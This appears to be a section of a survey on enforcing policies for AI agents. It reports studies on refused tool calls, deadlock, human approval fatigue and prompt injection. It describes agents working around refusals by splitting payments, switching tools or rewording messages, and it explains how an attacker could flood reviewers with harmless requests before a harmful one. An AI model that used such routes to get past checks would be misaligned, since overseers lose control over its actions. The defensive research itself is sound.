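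Penalties can justify very bad plans if the numbers are wrong. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) adds up the value of an agent's goals and subtracts the penalties for its violations. In its earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 points, and failing to stop water distribution after detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. If the hospital could open only with that water, breaking the rule would score 15, which is better than abandoning the hospital.

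Tummala and Inclezan prevent such trade-offs by assigning a special high penalty to breaking rules that protect people and rejecting any plan that incurs it. Their simulated car stops for pedestrians even in an emergency, so some of its plans are longer than a Risky agent's.

The new system planned in less than half a second in the room layouts, while Harders and Inclezan's system took two to four seconds. In the traffic scenarios, the new system took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds with six possible driving speeds and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds with eleven. The older system took less than two seconds but often chose unsuitable speeds. Ignoring rules about actions the car couldn't physically take reduced the new system's times to 2.6–3.4 seconds with six speeds and 4.5–6.0 seconds with eleven. The town had only 14 locations and 11 policy rules, so these times are weak evidence of how long planning would take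 in a real office.

In a vigilant agent, penalties can help the agent choose among allowed plans, for example when deciding which bill to postpone. They can't make a violation of R2 worthwhile, because the enforcement phase would refuse it. If the firm wants exceptions for emergencies, it has to write them into the policy.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

A language model may break a policy even after reading it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks with written rules. Without enforcement, the models made at least 33 calls that a formal version of the rules forbids. When LeanGuard checked each call before execution, none of the forbidden calls ran.

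The enforcement phase can respond to a forbidden call in several ways. If the assistant proposes the €30 payment after paying the invoice, the system could:

- block it silently;
- state the reason, for example that only €20 of today's limit remains;
- substitute an allowed action, such as scheduling the payment for tomorrow;
- refer the decision to a manager.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, compared silence, a generic refusal and a stated reason. In their system, a language model answers five fixed questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. They ran 70 attack cases with each type of response:

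| Response | Tasks completed | Tasks completed after a refusal | Refused at least twice | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2.9% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Stated reason | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0% |

The third and fourth columns cover only runs with a refusal. In one example, a planted note leads an agent to try to refund an attacker. The refusal includes the reason, which is that the user never named this recipient, and the agent then refunds the right person. Giving a reason plausibly helps, but the difference between 60% and 50% is only seven tasks.

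Sankar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger test. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without enforcement, 68.9% with bare refusals, and 70.9% when refusals included the broken rule and a hint. Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. They also helped agents meet a missing requirement, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and then carry out the refused action. This happened for 48 of 526 refused actions, compared with 34 of 620 after bare refusals. Most refused actions stayed blocked, which was the correct outcome for some of them.

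*Sapien* also gives the agent the policy before the agent acts. If *Sapien* refuses a call, it names the argument that failed and returns the code of the condition. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, adds a suggestion, such as not sending email to external addresses.

#### Substitute actions

After a refusal, LeanGuard can search for a similar call that the policy allows and prove that it is allowed. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 refusals caused by the values of a call's arguments. The search found an allowed alternative in 88 cases, with a median time of two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

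The search ran after the experiments, so its effect on task completion is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the substitutes were often useful, although agents that found the correction may also have been better at the rest of the task.

A substitute can comply with the policy and still be wrong. Reducing the €30 payment to €20 would satisfy R2, but the supplier may not accept part payment. LeanGuard therefore requires someone to define which changes preserve the user's intention.

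### When no allowed plan reaches the goal

An agent is in deadlock if no sequence of allowed actions reaches its goal. This happens to the paranoid Alice when her supervisor is busy. It also happens to the Safe mining robot in a layout where the silver is on a medium-risk square. The robot collects the gold and then waits indefinitely, unless the controller changes its mode.

A policy can create many deadlocks at once. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing records. Telecom tasks rarely did, and their completion rate stayed at about 75%.

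A planner with a complete model of a small domain can establish that no allowed plan of a given length exists, whereas a language model may keep trying. In *Permission Denied*, a strict policy blocked at least one action in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 refused connections. Among tasks that the restrictions affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones, though the refusals may not have caused the failures.

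Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose limiting the number of rejections and then making the agent stop with a stated reason. Their checks concern the quality of an agent's work, not a security policy, but the agent has the same need for a way to give up. They tested the idea with a small language model on five questions that each required linking four facts, running each question twice:

| Agent | Answered correctly | Declined | Reached an external limit |
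|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No checks, with a planner | 0 of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks, with a planner | 1 of 10 | 9 | 0 |

Planning made the agent with checks perform much worse. It split a budget of 12 steps among about four subtasks, and mistakes in early subtasks carried over into later ones.

The pilot had only 47 runs. For the agents with checks, the second run of each question gave the same result as the first, so "8 of 10" means four of five questions. These agents also had loop controls, such as a guard against repeating the same action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this guard alone might have prevented the endless searches.

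The office assistant could use the same approach. After a few refusals of the €30 payment, it could report that the bill is unpaid and that only €20 of the day's limit remains. It should still deliver the email summary, much as Glaze and Inclezan's agents complete as many subgoals as they can. It should also enter the €480 payment in the ledger before it stops, or R3 will remain unfulfilled.

### Asking a person

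A person can resolve a deadlock by approving an exception or changing the goal. But people pay less attention to each request when they receive too many, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

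The company blog Hyrax reports more direct evidence from Anthropic's tests, in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Fatigue may explain the decline during a session, but not why people missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of approving `python3 setup.py`, a short command that can run whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to approve the €30 payment should therefore mention the earlier €480 payment and the daily limit.

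Writing their own rules doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had written their own policies approved 67% of the overreaching actions in their prompts, compared with 40% in the human-in-the-loop group. The two groups' prompts covered different actions, so the policies may not have caused the difference.

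*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. A reviewer can read five requests carefully but may approve the three-hundredth out of habit. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many harmless requests before a harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent divides actions into tiers. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and declines some high-risk tasks.

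The firm could similarly refuse violations of R1 outright and ask a manager only about exceptions to R2. An assistant that plans around the daily limit would also request fewer exceptions.

### Allowed but unintended routes

A refusal blocks one action but doesn't change the agent's goal, so the agent may turn to a route that the policy allows but its author didn't intend. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee describes refusing several permission requests and the agent then continuing with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. A detailed explanation of a refusal can make such routes easier to find. If the office assistant learns that its payment exceeds the limit by €10, it might split the payment or look for a different payment tool.

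Rules that depend on history can block many of these routes. Splitting the €30 bill into two payments of €15 doesn't help under R2, because together they still exceed the remaining €20. Label tracking can stop the assistant from sending the price list in a reworded email. Refusals are part of the trace, so a rule can also count them and, for example, forbid all external email after three refused attempts to send confidential data.

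But such rules still miss payments that aren't in the trace or that go through a tool the policy doesn't cover. An agent can also cause harm without calling a tool. In the customer-service and travel tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks carried out through the text of the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

Even a complete trace doesn't show whether a permitted action serves the rule's purpose. The assistant could pay €20 of the bill today and €10 tomorrow without breaking R2. This is fine if the firm only wants to limit daily spending, but not if it wants a manager to look at large expenses. In that case, R2 is the wrong rule, and keeping more history won't fix it.

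There is little evidence on how often explanations make this problem worse. Sankar and colleagues had a language model look for executed calls that broke the written rules, including rules missing from the formal policy. It flagged 5.6% of episodes when refusals came without explanations and 6.5% when they came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Without enforcement, it flagged 9.7%. The model sometimes made mistakes, so these figures are only a rough measure of unintended behaviour.

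### Why knowing the rules doesn't strengthen the guarantee

Giving the assistant the policy changes its deliberation, D, but not the enforcement check, E. The soundness proof already covers every action that D could propose, so better proposals don't strengthen the guarantee. E keeps the assistant's payments within R2's limit of €500 whether the assistant understands R2 perfectly or misreads the limit as €5,000.

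A compliant plan can also become a violation before the agent carries it out. Alice's plan to greet Bob was compliant until he started working. The assistant may plan a €480 payment when the full limit is available, but a colleague's assistant may then spend €100 of it. The check before execution therefore has to use the current total, not the total when the assistant made the plan.

Knowing the rules mainly helps the agent make progress on its task, as it did for Prudentia. For example, the office assistant can request an approval in time, or recognise that a goal is impossible and stop.
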